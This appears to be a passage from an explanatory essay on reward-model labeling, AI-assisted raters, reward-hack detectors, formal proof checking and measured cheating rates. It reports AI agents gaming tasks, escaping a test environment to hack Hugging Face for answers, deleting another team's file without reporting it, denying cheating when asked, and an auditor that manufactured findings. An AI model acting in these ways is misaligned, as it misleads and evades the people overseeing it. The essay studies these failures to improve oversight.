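For relabelling, the items Sonnet got wrong matter most. There were 347 of these in every 1,000. Unaided raters got about 127 of them right, and raters with Sonnet's help got about 71. If the policy made the same mistakes as Sonnet, the help would have removed more than two-fifths of the labels that could correct them, even though overall accuracy fell by less than one point.

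Raters often saw the right answer among the candidates. In the lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so something else must have made the wrong answer more convincing, perhaps the reason given with it. Gemini often left raters little to do. On questions about world cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

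These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The effects also varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. Sonnet produced those candidates without web search, which may explain part of the drop.

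People and models made different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But when Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for choosing between people and the model in each combination did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

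They suggest showing raters evidence without the model's verdict, because Jain and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that people then relied on the model more sensibly. CriticGPT's record fits this advice. Labelers can test a critique that names a line of code and an input that breaks it, whereas they are mostly left to agree with a finished answer.

### Labelers who hand the work to a model

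Some labelers use AI without telling the developer. In September 2026, 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026). These few dismissals don't show how common the practice is.

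A human label is most useful where the person's mistakes differ from the policy's. Suppose a contractor pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice. If the chatbot and the policy learned from similar data, the chatbot may accept a false claim for the same reason that the policy made it. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, although different companies built them, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and the human raters'.

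Even a partial switch to chatbot labels can push the detection rate below the break-even point. Suppose labelers detect an exploit 40% of the time and a chatbot detects it 10% of the time. If half the labels secretly come from the chatbot, the average detection rate falls to 25%, and the reward model starts to favor the exploit. The developer might not notice, because labels from one chatbot tend to agree with each other, and agreement between labelers, the usual measure of label quality, could even improve.

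AI labels are sometimes at least as good as human ones, and a developer who knowingly uses them can test them on known errors and correct for what they miss. Undisclosed AI labels are a bigger risk because the developer counts them as independent human evidence.

### What AI reviewers overlook

An AI reviewer can also search for errors before a person does. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made a harder set, partly by deleting text.

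The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times added nothing, but pooling the comments from every system brought the total to 93. This strongly supports using different reviewers instead of repeating one. GPT-5.5 was also cheap, at about 30 cents per paper, compared with roughly $16 for a lawyer's quick comparison of two answers.

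All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed the details of one paper's preregistration (a public plan filed before the data come in) and a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Nothing left in the paper was false, so a reviewer had to know what should have been there to notice the problem. An answer that leaves out the opposing study is flawed in the same way, so AI reviewers may be little help with an exploit that most labelers already miss.

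The test didn't measure false alarms. In its best run, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to check them. An AI judge matched the comments to the errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

### Detectors and their false alarms

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) asked six mostly inexpensive models to decide whether each of about 5,000 transcripts contained a reward hack. The best model was right more than 93% of the time. Individual models wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of honest transcripts. Four of the stronger models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long sessions with tools than on other transcripts, although the two sets of transcripts differed in more than length.

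Because exploits are rare, even a 2.2% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions contain an exploit, as in Zhang's figure for overselling, and a detector catches 18 of them. It would also flag about 22 honest sessions at a false alarm rate of 2.2%, or about 346 at 35.3%. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agent logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

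The better detector could still help labelers a great deal as a filter. It flags 40 sessions, of which 18 contain an exploit. Labelers who review only the flagged sessions would therefore find exploits in 45% of them instead of 2%, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. But they would never see the two exploits the detector missed, so the developer would have to add a random sample of unflagged sessions to the queue and pay for careful reading of those.

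Developers may have to rely on AI models to check the longest records. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the evidence and still had doubts about how far it could trust the models.

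Recent experiments suggest that understanding the task is one factor that makes a detector more reliable. An honest agent that fails can look a lot like one that cheats. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) compares how well three models tell them apart, and the most capable model did best. When it tried the task itself, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, while the two smaller models succeeded in 2 and 0.

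Narrowing the question can also improve checking. The detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks for answers that an agent reached without doing the work. The clearest sign is a final value that matches the answer key but appears in nothing the agent ran or read. The paper tests the detector by inserting correct values into clean sessions. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 sessions where the value had no visible source and 2 of the 45 where code in the session had written it. A labeler who saw only the final answers would have approved all 83, because every value was correct.

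The detector also needs the whole record of what the agent did. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and had two AI judges look for agents that took them. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking. In all 41, their evidence came from the log of the agent's work because the code didn't show the exploit directly.

Training a better detector can teach it exploits of its own. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to investigate other models that had hidden bad habits. When they first rewarded it for alarming findings or for naming the hidden habit, it learned to manufacture alarming findings and to announce conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models without hidden habits,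 because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

Correctly detecting an exploit may come too late if other agents have already seen it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents could read their teammates' submissions. 94% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The agents copied the cheats without any retraining, so a better reward model wouldn't have stopped them in time, but deleting the rejected work from the shared record might have.

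### Checks that replace reading

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, so a person reading full time at ten seconds per line would need about 24 years to finish it.

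The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so nobody had to read it. The program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks.

A check like this closes the judgement gap on one question, whether the proof is valid. Confident prose doesn't raise the policy's reward, and a long proof doesn't make the checker less accurate. A policy trained on this reward can therefore improve at proofs that no labeler could follow.

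People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians define the function by an infinite sum, which has a finite value only in part of the complex plane, and then extend it to the rest. A careless formal statement might cover only the part where the sum has a finite value. The function is never zero there, so the statement would be true and Lean would accept a short proof of it, but that proof would not settle the Riemann hypothesis.

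An expert can read a statement of a few lines, along with the definitions it uses. The expert must also check that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem. For a famous conjecture, many people have already studied the formal statement. The risk is greater when the policy writes the statement as well as the proof, because it can earn the reward by choosing a statement that is easier to prove.

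A valid proof may also fail to explain why the result is true. A second version of Alpöge's proof, posted five days after the first, has 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions by computer, but people still have to judge whether a proof is clear or worth having.

Most requests have no formal statement, and a partial one can mislead. For example, someone could prove that the billing program that ignored refunds never returns a total below zero, whatever the list of charges. That proof covers infinitely many inputs, far more than any set of tests, but it misses the bug. To catch it, the formal statement would have to include the rule about refunds. A person can write that rule once, with an expert's help if necessary, and then apply it to every program the policy produces.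 Otherwise, labelers would have to find the same bug again in each new batch, and the programming experiments showed that they often miss such bugs.

### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key is a much simpler check, but people usually write it, and they make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49. Several of its answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

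Errors in the answer key matter more as the policy improves. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, and the policy's mistakes never match them. The table shows how 1,000 answers would be marked.

| | Policy that is right 60% of the time | Policy that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 400 | 20 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 24 | 39 |
| Share of "wrong" marks that are mistaken | 6% | 66% |

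The answer key is a good source of gold labels for the weaker policy. But two-thirds of the stronger policy's apparent errors are errors in the key, and training on those labels would teach the policy to reproduce them.

With the stronger policy, an expert could find nearly all the bad entries by rechecking only the 59 questions where the policy and the key disagree. This would miss any question where both give the same wrong answer. The expert should also work through each problem before reading the policy's explanation, because if changing the key raises the policy's reward, training can teach it to argue persuasively that the key is wrong.

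### Do the newest models exploit rewards less often?

The best agents rarely cheat on one recent test, which is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 25 scenarios. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this, so a labeler who checked only the free space would have approved the work.

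Some of the results come from Gray Swan's own page, and others come from press reports by Faisal and InternetUA (*Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
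| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests progress within one company, although the models may also differ in size and purpose. Cheating rates vary too much between companies for release date alone to explain the differences. Grok 4.7, for example, is a recent model but cheated in half its runs.

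Comparisons with older tests don't establish the trend either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured 13 earlier models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Those rates are lower than many of Gray Swan's, but the tasks were different, and the same model will cheat more on a test with more tempting shortcuts.

Other results from 2026 are worse for the leading companies. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, so questioning a model is a poor substitute for checking its work. In Kouremetis's study, published the same month, 21 of the 22 models cheated under ordinary instructions. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that Claude Opus and Sonnet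 reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and an OpenAI model did so in about half. A rate below 1% on one benchmark is weaker evidence about situations outside that benchmark than about those in it.

All these rates also count only the exploits that a person or program detected. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described false claims about solutions that a quick first reading had missed. If newer models' exploits are harder to see, part of any measured decline could come from graders missing more of them.

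If the lowest rate is accurate and holds in ordinary use, a batch of 1,000 sessions would contain about eight exploits. If labelers caught a quarter of them, the developer would have two corrective labels, which is too few to teach a reward model much. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, the same batch would contain 628 exploits and yield 157 corrections. Random relabeling therefore helps most when a model still cheats often. A developer whose model rarely cheats would do better to spend most of the labeling budget on finding the few sessions worth a careful look.
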